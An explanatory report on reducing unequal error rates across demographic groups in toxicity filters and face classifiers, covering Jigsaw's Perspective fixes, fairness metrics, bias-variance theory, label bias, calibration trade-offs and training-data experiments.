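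The random control also shows that the improvement came from the choice of passages, not simply from adding more text or from adding well-edited encyclopedia prose to training data that otherwise contained only arguments between Wikipedia editors. The control models were trained on just as many extra passages from the same encyclopedia, and their gaps did not shrink.

The researchers gave no margin of error for the sums, though they plotted the results of all ten models. The notebook has results for three models per training set, this time summing squared differences in the threshold-free measure. The total was 0.036 for the baseline, 0.076 for the random control and 0.016 for the targeted text. The targeted text again did best, but the large difference between the baseline and the control suggests that a few terms can change such totals a lot.

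The researchers selected the targeted passages, unlike the random ones, by both identity term and length. They wrote that balancing by length was especially important, but they published no comparison with targeted text that wasn't matched for length. The experiment therefore supports using the two criteria together but doesn't show how much each contributed.

The experiment also leaves open how well adding training data works on real comments. Template sentences such as "___ people are gross and universally terrible" are very simple, and few people who attack a group online write that way. Sarcasm, quotation and coded insults are much harder to classify. The difference in style between the added text and the test sentences is less of a worry. After learning from encyclopedia articles, the model did better on sentences like "I am gay", so at least some of what it learned carried over.

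The list of terms is a bigger limitation. The same researchers chose the words, looked for imbalances in them, and tested the model on a list of such words, so a group that nobody thought of would be missing from the whole process. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page from the research project behind Perspective, says that failing to find a bias only means that the method used to look for it failed.

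Even for the listed terms, the fix left an average distance of about 10 percentage points, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that there was "still room for improvement".

### What Jigsaw put into the live product

The experiment used a research model trained on public Wikipedia comments. Perspective, Jigsaw's product, was trained on a larger, proprietary collection that also included comments from news sites such as The New York Times. Improving the research model would not have helped any commenter unless Jigsaw made a similar change to Perspective.

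*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes short standard documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, and uses Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity filter, as an example. It attributes the more equal results of Perspective's fifth version to techniques that the Perspective team had applied to the first version. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues write that for the sixth version, Jigsaw added training data to even out the share of toxic comments for certain identity words. Most of the added data was short comments, where the imbalance was largest.

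These are the company's own statements, and they do not include how many examples Jigsaw added to the live product or what else changed between the first version and the sixth. Comparing the two versions is therefore more like the face audits than the controlled experiment, though Jigsaw at least disclosed what kind of data it added and which terms needed it.

### A flaw in the first measure

The 2018 experiment used pinned AUC as its threshold-free measure. To find it for "gay", a tester takes the sentences containing "gay", adds an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, and calculates the AUC of the combined set. If harmless sentences with "gay" score as high as toxic sentences about other groups, the pinned AUC falls.

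A year later, Jigsaw's researchers showed in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) that pinned AUC depends on the share of a group's test sentences that are toxic, even if the model treats the group exactly the same. When they randomly removed half of the harmless sentences from the 1,514 template sentences containing "gay", the pinned AUC of Perspective's first version rose from 0.87 to 0.91, making the model look less biased although it hadn't changed.

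This does not undermine the 2018 experiment, because half of each term's template sentences were toxic. But real comments about different groups contain different proportions of abuse, so pinned AUC is unreliable for them.

The replacement was a set of five measures. Four of them compare comments about a group with the rest of the comments, and one looks only at the comments about the group. The most useful one for Perspective's original fault takes a harmless comment that mentions the group and a toxic comment that does not, and gives the probability that the toxic one scores higher. (Its full name is "background positive, subgroup negative AUC".) Subtracting it from 1 gives the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. On the template sentences, the shares were:

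| Term in the harmless sentence | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 57% | 9% |
| gay | 43% | 16% |
| lesbian | 33% | 2% |
| transgender | 7% | 1% |

The first version of Perspective more often than not gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. By the sixth version this error had become uncommon, but it still occurred in about one in six pairs where the harmless sentence contained "gay".

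A second measure compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, and it barely changed for "gay". A harmless sentence with the word scored higher than one without it 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the sixth. The added data lowered the scores enough to put most of these sentences below the toxic ones, but they still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences. A site that deletes everything above a high threshold would make far fewer mistakes with the sixth version, but moderators who read the highest-scoring comments first would still tend to see harmless comments about gay people before other harmless comments.

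Among template sentences containing "gay", the first version ranked toxic ones, such as "I hate all gay", above harmless ones, such as "I am gay", 98% of the time. Its fault was that it scored both kinds too high. On these sentences, a separate, higher threshold for comments with "gay" would have removed most of the errors without any new training data.

### Tests on real comments

Jigsaw also needed to know whether the improvement held for real comments. Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, had made about two million of its comments public, and Jigsaw sponsored the effort, according to TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab*. Jigsaw had people label 1.8 million of these comments for toxicity and about 450,000 for the groups mentioned in them.

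Raters answered questions such as which genders or religions a comment referred to, so they could label a comment about "same-sex marriage" as about gay people, even though a list of the usual terms would have missed it. The labels also confirmed that abuse was unevenly spread. About 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those mentioning homosexuality and about 14% of those mentioning women.

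Borkan and colleagues found larger gaps on these comments than on the templates. They reported comments of under 100 characters separately, because most of the comments Jigsaw had added were that short. On short comments, the sixth version did better than the first for most groups and on most measures. In the first version, the scores of toxic and harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could have separated them. In the sixth version, the harmless ones tended to score lower than before.

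There was much less change when comments of all lengths were counted. The researchers suggested that the fix might not have carried over to longer comments, but these also had smaller gaps to begin with. In *Conversation—AI*, a slide presentation on Jigsaw's work, Vasserman reports "real improvement" on the synthetic tests and "mixed results" on the real ones.

Some groups did not improve even on short comments. Borkan and colleagues give "black" and "asian" as examples and note that Jigsaw had added no harmless training data for them. The gains appeared mainly for groups where Jigsaw had added data, which is evidence that the added data caused the improvement. A better network or a general increase in training data would probably have improved the scores for comments about Black people too, particularly since these were among the comments that Perspective most often scored too high.

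The result for "black" also exposes a weakness in finding gaps by counting words. In the Wikipedia collection, "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so only about 11% of the comments containing it were toxic. The word therefore needed very little extra text under the balancing rule. But "black" is also a colour, and harmless comments about black cats or paint may have hidden an imbalance in comments about Black people. Dixon and colleagues had mentioned words with several meanings, including "white" and "black", as a problem for future work. Jigsaw did not publish the equivalent counts for Perspective's own training data, so this explanation is a guess.

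Jigsaw's public claims were sometimes broader than these results. *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019), an article about the separate problem of high scores for African-American English, mentions an earlier company blog post that said Jigsaw's work had helped reduce bias that might affect people who identify as gay, homosexual or black. The tests support this for "gay" and "homosexual". For "black", they show no improvement on short real comments. On the templates, harmless sentences with the word scored slightly higher than before, relative to other harmless sentences.

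### Looking for better data and better methods

Wikipedia articles were a convenient source of harmless text, but they contain few sentences in which people describe themselves. In March 2018 Google launched a website to collect such sentences. *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018) describes the effort, called Project Respect, which asked LGBTIQ+ people and their supporters for positive statements such as "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out". Staff also gathered statements at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco. Google planned to release them as an open dataset that any developer could use for training.

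These statements were much closer than encyclopedia articles to the sentences that users had complained about in 2017. But people who contribute to a campaign for positive statements are unlikely to write the way they do when arguing under a news story. A model could learn that proud, cheerful sentences about being gay are harmless and still flag an irritated but civil comment on the same subject. Hutchinson did not say how many statements were collected or whether Jigsaw had used them in Perspective.

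In April 2019, Jigsaw also launched a competition for outsiders to build a less biased toxicity classifier, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw’s AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Entrants used the Civil Comments data, which later became a common dataset for research on performance gaps between groups. Their scores combined the overall AUC with three AUCs calculated for each identity group, so a team could not win with a high overall AUC alone.

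More than 3,000 teams took part. Vasserman reports that the winners used BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of general text, and gave training comments different weights depending on the identities they mentioned. Weighting makes errors on some comments count for more during training. Like adding examples, it can correct an imbalance, but it only works with comments already in the collection.

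The competition had less effect on available software than its size might suggest. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the team at Unitary, a content-moderation company, wrote that it found none of the trained models from Jigsaw's competitions had been released publicly. Unitary trained its own versions to publish. Perspective later moved to a multilingual model called Charformer, according to Jigsaw's *Research*, so the tests of the sixth version describe a system that Jigsaw has since replaced.

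## Theory: which part of a gap more data can remove

After the companies' updates, Microsoft's gap on the parliamentary photographs nearly disappeared, IBM's halved, and Perspective still tended to rate harmless comments about gay people as more toxic than other harmless comments. More training data can close some gaps completely but hardly affects others, depending on where the errors come from. Chen and colleagues split each group's error rate into noise, bias and variance, and match each part with a different remedy.

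### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a company trains the same type of gender classifier a thousand times, each time on a new random sample of 10,000 photographs. Some faces will get different labels from different classifiers. The label that most of the classifiers give a photograph is its main prediction. The optimal prediction is the best guess anyone could make from that photograph if they knew exactly what share of the people who look like this in a photograph are women.

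- Noise is the chance that the optimal prediction is wrong. If a blurred picture could equally well show a man or a woman, even the best guess fails half the time. Another name for noise is irreducible error.
- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the optimal one. Most of the thousand classifiers get such a face wrong, so bad luck with one sample isn't the reason. (In this statistical sense, the word has nothing to do with prejudice.)
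- Variance is how often a single classifier departs from the main prediction because of the particular photographs in its sample.

Averaging each quantity over the members of group *a* gives *N<sub>a</sub>*, *B<sub>a</sub>* and *V<sub>a</sub>*, and then:

Error<sub>a</sub> = *N<sub>a</sub>* + *B<sub>a</sub>* + *V<sub>a</sub>*

Gap = |(*N*<sub>0</sub> − *N*<sub>1</sub>) + (*B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*<sub>1</sub>) + (*V*<sub>0</sub> − *V*<sub>1</sub>)|

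When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the noise and variance averages in these formulas are weighted. Variance counts negatively on faces where the main prediction differs from the optimal one, because a classifier that disagrees with the majority there makes the optimal prediction. Where nearly all the classifiers agree with the optimal prediction, the weights are close to 1 and the unweighted sum is a good approximation.

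More examples reduce variance, because large samples resemble each other more than small ones do. A group can have high variance because the training set contains few of its members, or because its members differ a lot from one another. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, because a very simple one may fit one group well and the other badly, however many examples it is trained on. To reduce noise, a developer has to give the classifier new information about each case, such as a sharper photograph or, for a reply, the comment it responds to.

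Chen and colleagues show how to look for the missing information, using a program that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among managers and executives, the program missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations. The researchers suggest that the available data explained managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help.

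If two groups have different amounts of noise, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. Chen and colleagues call this Proposition 1, and it follows from the formula for the gap. If the noise is 5% in one group and 1% in the other, the optimal classifier, which has no bias or variance, has a gap of 4 percentage points. Closing that gap with the same inputs means adding 4 points of bias or variance to the second group's errors, which makes the classifier less accurate for that group.

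Some fairness methods narrow a gap by making predictions less accurate for the better-served group. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) analyse their own method of this kind, which replaces the individual scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's average score. They call it unsatisfactory because few doctors or judges would accept discarding useful information at random.

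### Learning curves

A learning curve describes how a group's error falls as the number of its training examples, *n*, grows. Chen and colleagues use this formula, which fits many kinds of machine learning well:

error = *a* · *n*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *d*

The first term shrinks as examples are added, and *b* sets how fast. The constant *d* is what would remain with unlimited data, which is the noise plus any remaining bias.

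In this example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term. Group A has 40,000 examples and a floor of 0.01, so its error is 2 ÷ 200 + 0.01, or 2%. Group B has only 400 examples. The table shows what happens as a company collects more of them, first if group B's floor is 0.05 and then if it is 0.01, like group A's.

| Examples from group B | Error, floor 0.05 | Gap, percentage points | Error, floor 0.01 | Gap, percentage points |
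|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 13 | 11% | 9 |
| 1,600 | 10% | 8 | 6% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 5 | 3% | 1 |
| 40,000 | 6% | 4 | 2% | 0 |

If the two groups have equal floors, giving them equal numbers of examples closes the gap. With unequal floors, a gap of 4 points remains at 40,000 examples each, and it stays at 4 if the company keeps adding data for both groups. Unlimited data for group B alone would lower its error to 5%, still 3 points above group A's. Most of the improvement comes early, with the first 1,200 extra examples removing 5 points of error and the last 30,000 removing 1.

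A company with only 400 examples can't easily tell how high its floor is. A curve with *a* = 2.8 and a floor of 0.01 also gives an error of 15% at 400 examples, but it falls to 2.4% at 40,000 instead of 6%. At 200 examples the two curves differ by less than 2 points, which chance variation in a small test could easily hide. Chen and colleagues estimated from their census curves that unlimited data would still leave gaps between men and women of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. They acknowledge that floors are hard to estimate. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used straight lines instead because they found that small changes in the data altered such curves too much.

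### Data from other groups, and the best mix

The simple curve counts only a group's own examples, but a classifier can also learn about one group from another. Eyes and jaws have much in common across skin colours. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore add a term for the whole training set. In the notation used above, the error for group *g* is roughly:

error<sub>g</sub> = *a<sub>g</sub>* · *n<sub>g</sub>*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c<sub>g</sub>* · *n*<sup>−*q*</sup> + *d<sub>g</sub>*

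Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, *a<sub>g</sub>* is zero and an additional example helps equally, whichever group it comes from. If a company trains a separate model for each group, *c<sub>g</sub>* is zero and other groups' data doesn't help. Most cases fall between these two. The formula assumes that other groups' data never hurts performance, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception in a collection of skin images.

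They then asked which allocation (each group's share of the training set) gives the lowest error over the whole population. If *w<sub>g</sub>* is a group's share of the population, its best share of the training set is proportional to (*w<sub>g</sub>* · *a<sub>g</sub>*)<sup>1/(1+*b*)</sup>. The table applies this formula to a training set of 10,000 and a minority that makes up 10% of the population, again with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 for both groups. It leaves out the other two terms, which don't depend on the allocation.

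| Minority share of training data | Minority error | Majority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the population | 6.3% | 2.1% | 2.53% |
| 19%, the best for overall error | 4.6% | 2.2% | 2.46% |
| 50%, balanced data | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.83% |

Even a company that cares only about overall error should therefore over-represent the minority in its training data. When the data matches the population's proportions, the majority already has 9,000 examples, so one more lowers the error very little. An extra minority example lowers the overall error three times as much, although it helps only a tenth of the people. But the allocation with the lowest overall error still leaves a gap of more than 2 points between the groups. Balanced data closes the gap but slightly raises the overall error.

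The result depends on the two groups being about equally hard to learn. If the minority is much easier to learn, its best share of the training data can be below its share of the population. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) reach a related conclusion for a single, simple linear model serving two groups. If the groups are very different and the developer doesn't already know how their characteristics are distributed, the best sample sizes are closer to equal.

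Allocation can also matter very little. Alloula and colleagues consider a network that has already learned to turn each input into a list of numbers, and a developer who retrains only its final step. Among items with the same correct label, let *ε* be the largest difference between two groups in the probability that an item's list falls in any given set. If *ε* is 0, the lists don't help identify the group of an item whose label is known. The researchers prove that changing the groups' shares in the retraining data can change a group's accuracy by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. If *ε* is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the allocation can't change either group's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a large *ε* doesn't guarantee that allocation will have a large effect.

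### When the labels are wrong

These results assume that the labels are correct and that the new examples come from the population the product will serve. A million studio portraits of darker-skinned women may do little for a classifier that must classify blurred pictures from a shop camera. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that separate test results for each group may also be misleading if the way people get into a dataset is skewed.

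Wrong labels are harder to notice. Label bias is systematic error in the labels, which *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines as labels matching the truth at different rates in different groups. Suppose raters mark 20% of the harmless comments in one dialect as toxic. A model trained on 100 of these comments will estimate their chance of being labelled toxic at 20%, give or take 8 points. With 10,000 comments, the margin shrinks to 0.8 points. The correct figure is zero, so the extra data doesn't remove the 20-point error. A test set labelled by the same raters would still show the model improving.

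Mild label bias can be harmless for yes-or-no decisions. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analyze what happens with unlimited data when raters wrongly reject a fixed share of one group's deserving members. Suppose 90% of the job applicants with strong CVs in that group are good at the job. If raters reject a fifth of the good ones, 72% of applicants with strong CVs are still labeled "good", and the rule that best fits the labels accepts everyone with a strong CV. If raters reject half, only 45% are labeled "good", and the best-fitting rule rejects everyone in the group, so more data can't help. Toxicity scores are more vulnerable than yes-or-no decisions because any amount of label bias shifts them.

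Li and colleagues tested the effect of biased labels using 1,471 tweets that people had rated for offensive language. For each tweet, they used the label from the available rater whose judgements were most biased against African-American English, and they compared the results with more careful labels. As they added training tweets, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank towards zero when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the careful ones. The biased labels also made African-American English look like the better-served dialect, so a company using them to decide where to collect more data would have chosen the wrong group. Because the researchers picked the most biased labels on purpose, ordinary datasets may show a much smaller effect.

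Constraining the model can sometimes correct errors that more data can't. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring a classifier to accept the same share of the people labeled as deserving in each group can recover the best classifier from biased labels. Their proof needs strong conditions, including that the two groups actually contain equal shares of deserving people.

### Why some error rates cannot all be equal

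A risk score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. Of the comments with a toxicity score of 0.7, for example, 70% should be toxic, whether or not they mention gay people. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, showed that calibration can conflict with equal error rates. The news organization ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

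Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they are connected:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The base rate *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that are right. In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV were 65% and FNR 35% in both groups, FPR would have to be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

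Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that if a score is calibrated, its average can be the same across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof holds even if the developer knows the exact risk for every combination of characteristics, so more training examples can't remove the conflict.

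Gender labels nearly meet both exceptions. Women were 46% of the darker-skinned politicians in the parliamentary set and 43% of the lighter-skinned ones, and a good classifier makes few mistakes on portraits. If, in each group, 99% of its "female" labels were right and it missed 1% of the women, the groups' false positive rates would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points under Chouldechova's formula.

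Toxicity scores meet neither exception. In Civil Comments, 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A filter with a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% on both sets would wrongly flag 13.6% of the harmless comments mentioning homosexuality and 3% of harmless comments overall.

The theorem applies to a single output, so the conflict can be partly avoided by using two. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes requiring calibrated scores and equal error rates for the decisions based on them. Setting a separate threshold for each group is one way to equalize error rates. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. The scores stay calibrated, but more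 people in the second group are wrongly flagged.

### The two company cases

The noise in a set of photographs can't be much higher than the error rate of the best classifier tested on them. Even counting undetected faces as errors, Microsoft's 2018 version failed on only about 4% of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary set. Most of the 21% to 35% error in 2017 must therefore have been bias and variance, unless Microsoft had trained on those photographs. By the same reasoning, most of IBM's remaining 17% error in 2018 was also bias and variance, so IBM could have reduced it further without any new kind of input.

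The share of the gap due to variance, which more photographs would reduce, is unknown. A badly placed cut-off between "male" and "female" would count as bias. If IBM's half a million "balanced" images included tens of thousands of darker-skinned women, a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain its classifier's remaining errors. An unsuitable model, or training photographs unlike the official portraits, would be a more plausible cause.

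The learning curve doesn't describe what Jigsaw did, because the curve depends only on the number of examples and Jigsaw changed the share of toxic comments among those containing certain words. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) treats the fault as selection bias, in which the dataset over-represents toxic comments with identity terms compared with a hypothetical, fairer dataset. Its method reweights the existing comments, which reduces the model's discrimination about as much as adding text does.

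Changing the proportions makes the model's scores less well calibrated. A model that learned exactly the 9.6% toxic share Jigsaw's researchers aimed for would tend to score comments about homosexuality too low on a site like Civil Comments. Site owners may well accept that to get fewer false positives.

Toxicity filters probably also face more noise than gender classifiers do. Li and colleagues point out that some words are insults when outsiders use them but not within the community that has reclaimed them. A filter that receives only the text can't identify the speaker, and adding more comments of the same kind won't change that. It also won't correct the bias of raters, who are more likely to mark tweets as offensive when they are in African-American English.

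## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers outside IBM and Microsoft can train their own models and change only who is in the training data, though they can't retrain the companies' classifiers with and without the extra photographs. In some of these experiments, adding data from a group raised accuracy for that group by several percentage points. In others it made no difference, and sometimes it did harm.

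### Whether skin colour itself causes the gender errors

To add the right photographs, a developer needs to know what the old ones lacked. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) tested the most obvious possible gap, skin colour. The ten researchers, all at IBM, assembled a near copy of the parliamentary set, with 1,204 portraits, and ran it through the August 2018 version of IBM's gender classifier. The classifier mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women, close to the second audit's result from the same month.

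The researchers then lightened the skin of the 212 darker-skinned women. Dark and light skin in these portraits differed in brightness but hardly in hue, so they could adjust the brightness and leave the rest of the face unchanged. They used a simple shift in brightness and a slower method that gave more natural pictures. The classifier had misclassified 5 of the 212 women whom it got right after the simple shift, and 9 whom it got right after the slower method. Darkening the portraits of 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new mistakes with the simple shift and two with the slower method.

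The classifier originally made only about 37 mistakes on the darker-skinned women, and lightening their skin corrected between a seventh and a quarter of those mistakes. That is more than the "minimal" effect Muthukumar and colleagues attribute to skin colour by itself, though most of the mistakes must have had another cause.

The researchers next tested whether hair length explained the gap in accuracy between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women. The classifier was right on 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women, so the gap remained when hair length was the same. It also remained when the researchers trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. One of these was right on 66% of darker-skinned women and about 80% of lighter-skinned women. A further analysis suggested that lips, eyes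 and cheeks mattered to the classification, and that the networks treated make-up as a sign of a female face.

If this is right, a company would need to train its classifier on pictures of actual darker-skinned women, with their range of faces, haircuts and make-up. Darkening photographs of white women would not repair it. But the experiment altered only the test pictures, not the training data, so it did not measure how much adding such pictures would help.

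### Face recognition with balanced training data

Researchers have varied the training data more systematically for face recognition than for gender classification. Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. It works well if pairs of the same person score much higher than pairs of different people.

Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested ArcFace, a leading open-source model at the time, whose training data was about 27% female. The model's similarity scores for photos of the same person and for photos of different people were closer together for women than for men. On mugshots of African Americans, the two averages were 10.3 standard deviations apart for men and 8.7 for women. In three of the four test collections, a threshold that gave men one false match in 100,000 comparisons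 gave women about one in 10,000.

To test whether the shortage of women in the training data caused the gap, the researchers trained two new networks from scratch, each on a collection with as many women as men and as many photographs of women as of men. The gap shrank on one test collection, but women's scores were generally still closer together than men's. The researchers concluded that training data was not the main reason for the gap. However, the new networks were smaller than the original, and the researchers did not train the same small network on unbalanced data for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that balancing the data was not enough to close the gap, but it can't measure how much balancing helped.

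Removing test photographs of women wearing make-up did more, reducing the difference between men and women on mugshots of white people from 1.4 standard deviations to 0.9. Adding more people from a group to the training set will not necessarily remove a difference that comes from how they present themselves to the camera.

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained ArcFace on 89 mixes of people labeled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian in their dataset. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. The table shows how often the models correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points.

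| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 9.0 |
| African only | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 7.9 |
| Caucasian only | 66.5% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 17.7 |
| Asian only | 55.7% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 10.3 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 1.9 |

Training only on African faces gave a smaller gap and a slightly higher average accuracy than training on balanced data. The difference could easily be chance, though the researchers present it as evidence against balancing. They also tried 22 almost balanced mixes, in which each group made up between 23% and 30% of the people. The variance in accuracy between groups, their measure of bias, ranged from 8.2 to 14.3 across these mixes. Balanced data had a variance of 13.5 and African-only data 8.8, both within that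 range.

A model trained only on Asian faces was right on 66% of Asian pairs, worse than models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces. In the training pictures of Asian and Indian people, the face filled more of the frame than in the test pictures, which may explain the result.

The training mix with the smallest gap, a quarter African and three quarters Asian faces, is a poor choice for a company because it lowered accuracy for all four groups compared with balanced data. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell most for Caucasian faces.

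Gwilliam and colleagues also tried adding data, which is closer to what the companies said they did. They started with 10 photographs each of 2,500 people from every group and added 12,500 photographs from one group. In nearly every comparison, accuracy rose more when the added photographs showed people already in the set than when they showed new people. Adding more photographs of the same Caucasian people raised accuracy on African faces about as much as on Caucasian ones.

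Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* that a training set with equal head counts can still be unbalanced, because some people have the typical features of their labelled group much more strongly than others. They used software to score each person on this and removed low-scoring people from the groups with the lowest average scores. They report that models trained on the resulting data were fairer and more accurate than models trained on similarly sized sets with equal head counts. Their examples suggest that a low score can also indicate a wrong label, so part of the benefit may have come from removing mislabelled data.

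### Leaving a group out of a face detector's training

A third task is face detection, which means finding the faces in a picture before software labels or matches them. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex, then trained a detector with one ethnic group left out at a time, keeping the number of training images the same. The table shows the share of each group's faces that the detector found.

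| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of the training data did not noticeably reduce detection of those groups. The detector even found slightly more Asian faces when trained without them. Leaving out Black faces lowered the share of Black faces it found by 2 to 3 percentage points. But every version of the detector, including those trained on Black faces, found them less often than faces from any other group.

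The same experiment with men and women shows why it is risky to judge a change by the gap alone. With everyone in the training data, the detector found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. With women removed from the training data, it found 74.5% of women's faces and 73.1% of men's. The gap roughly halved because the detector got worse at finding women's faces.

One person assigned all the labels by eye, and each result is an average of only three training runs, so differences of about a point may not be meaningful. About 71% of the images were labelled White, and the researchers did not test leaving that group out.

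### When a group's share of the data matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues tried to find out why some groups respond to extra data and others do not. They used coloured digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and the Civil Comments collection. For each characteristic, such as a patient's sex or whether a comment mentions religion, they divided the data into two groups and built 11 training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

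For some groups, accuracy barely changed with their share of the training data. A chest X-ray model did about as well on patients over 60 whether its final training set contained only such patients or none. The effect was larger for skin-lesion images grouped by source collection, where a group's accuracy rose by about 13 points as its share went from 0 to 100%.

Contrary to the usual explanations, groups did not reliably gain more than others if they had been rare in the model's earlier training or if the model had initially performed badly on them.

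Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each comment into a list of numbers. Under this hypothesis, if the lists for toxic comments about religion are similar to those for other toxic comments, and the same is true of harmless comments, an example from either group teaches the network the same thing, so the mix of groups in the training data makes little difference. If the lists differ, the network needs examples from both groups.

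In the coloured-digit experiment, the network had to say whether a red or green digit was odd or even, so colour was irrelevant to the answer. The lists for red and green digits were similar, and the network did equally well on green digits after training only on red ones. Low and high digits produced more distinct lists, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply when the training data had few digits from that set.

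The researchers' theorem sets an upper limit on the effect, and this limit is lower the more alike the two groups' lists are. For most groups the limit allowed changes of up to 25 points, but when the researchers retrained only the final step, the measured changes for comments and medical images were no more than about 2 points.

The main evidence for the hypothesis is correlational. Groups with more distinct lists were more sensitive to the mix. The researchers also trained an X-ray model in a way that made the groups' lists more alike. The model's small sensitivity to the mix disappeared, but its overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

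### The results for Civil Comments

The comments experiment is the closest of these to Jigsaw's problem. Alloula and colleagues used BERT, as the winners of Jigsaw's competition had. The last two columns give the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, as a group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%. Each figure is an average of the results for comments that mention the topic and comments that do not. Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on toxic comments and on harmless ones.

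| Topic mentioned | Share of these comments that are toxic | Whole network retrained | Only the final step retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 26% | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Race | 26% | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Religion | 13% | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Gender | 15% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| None (random split) | 11% | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The mix of training data mattered most for sexual orientation, which was also the subject of the best-known complaints about Perspective. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by almost as much, so the choice of threshold does not fully explain the improvement. The result supports Jigsaw's view that a model needs suitable examples specifically about gay people.

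Alloula and colleagues' experiment differs from Jigsaw's. Jigsaw added only harmless text, to correct the proportion of toxic comments. Alloula and colleagues varied the amounts of toxic and harmless comments together, and they report overall accuracy for each topic but not whether the model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments.

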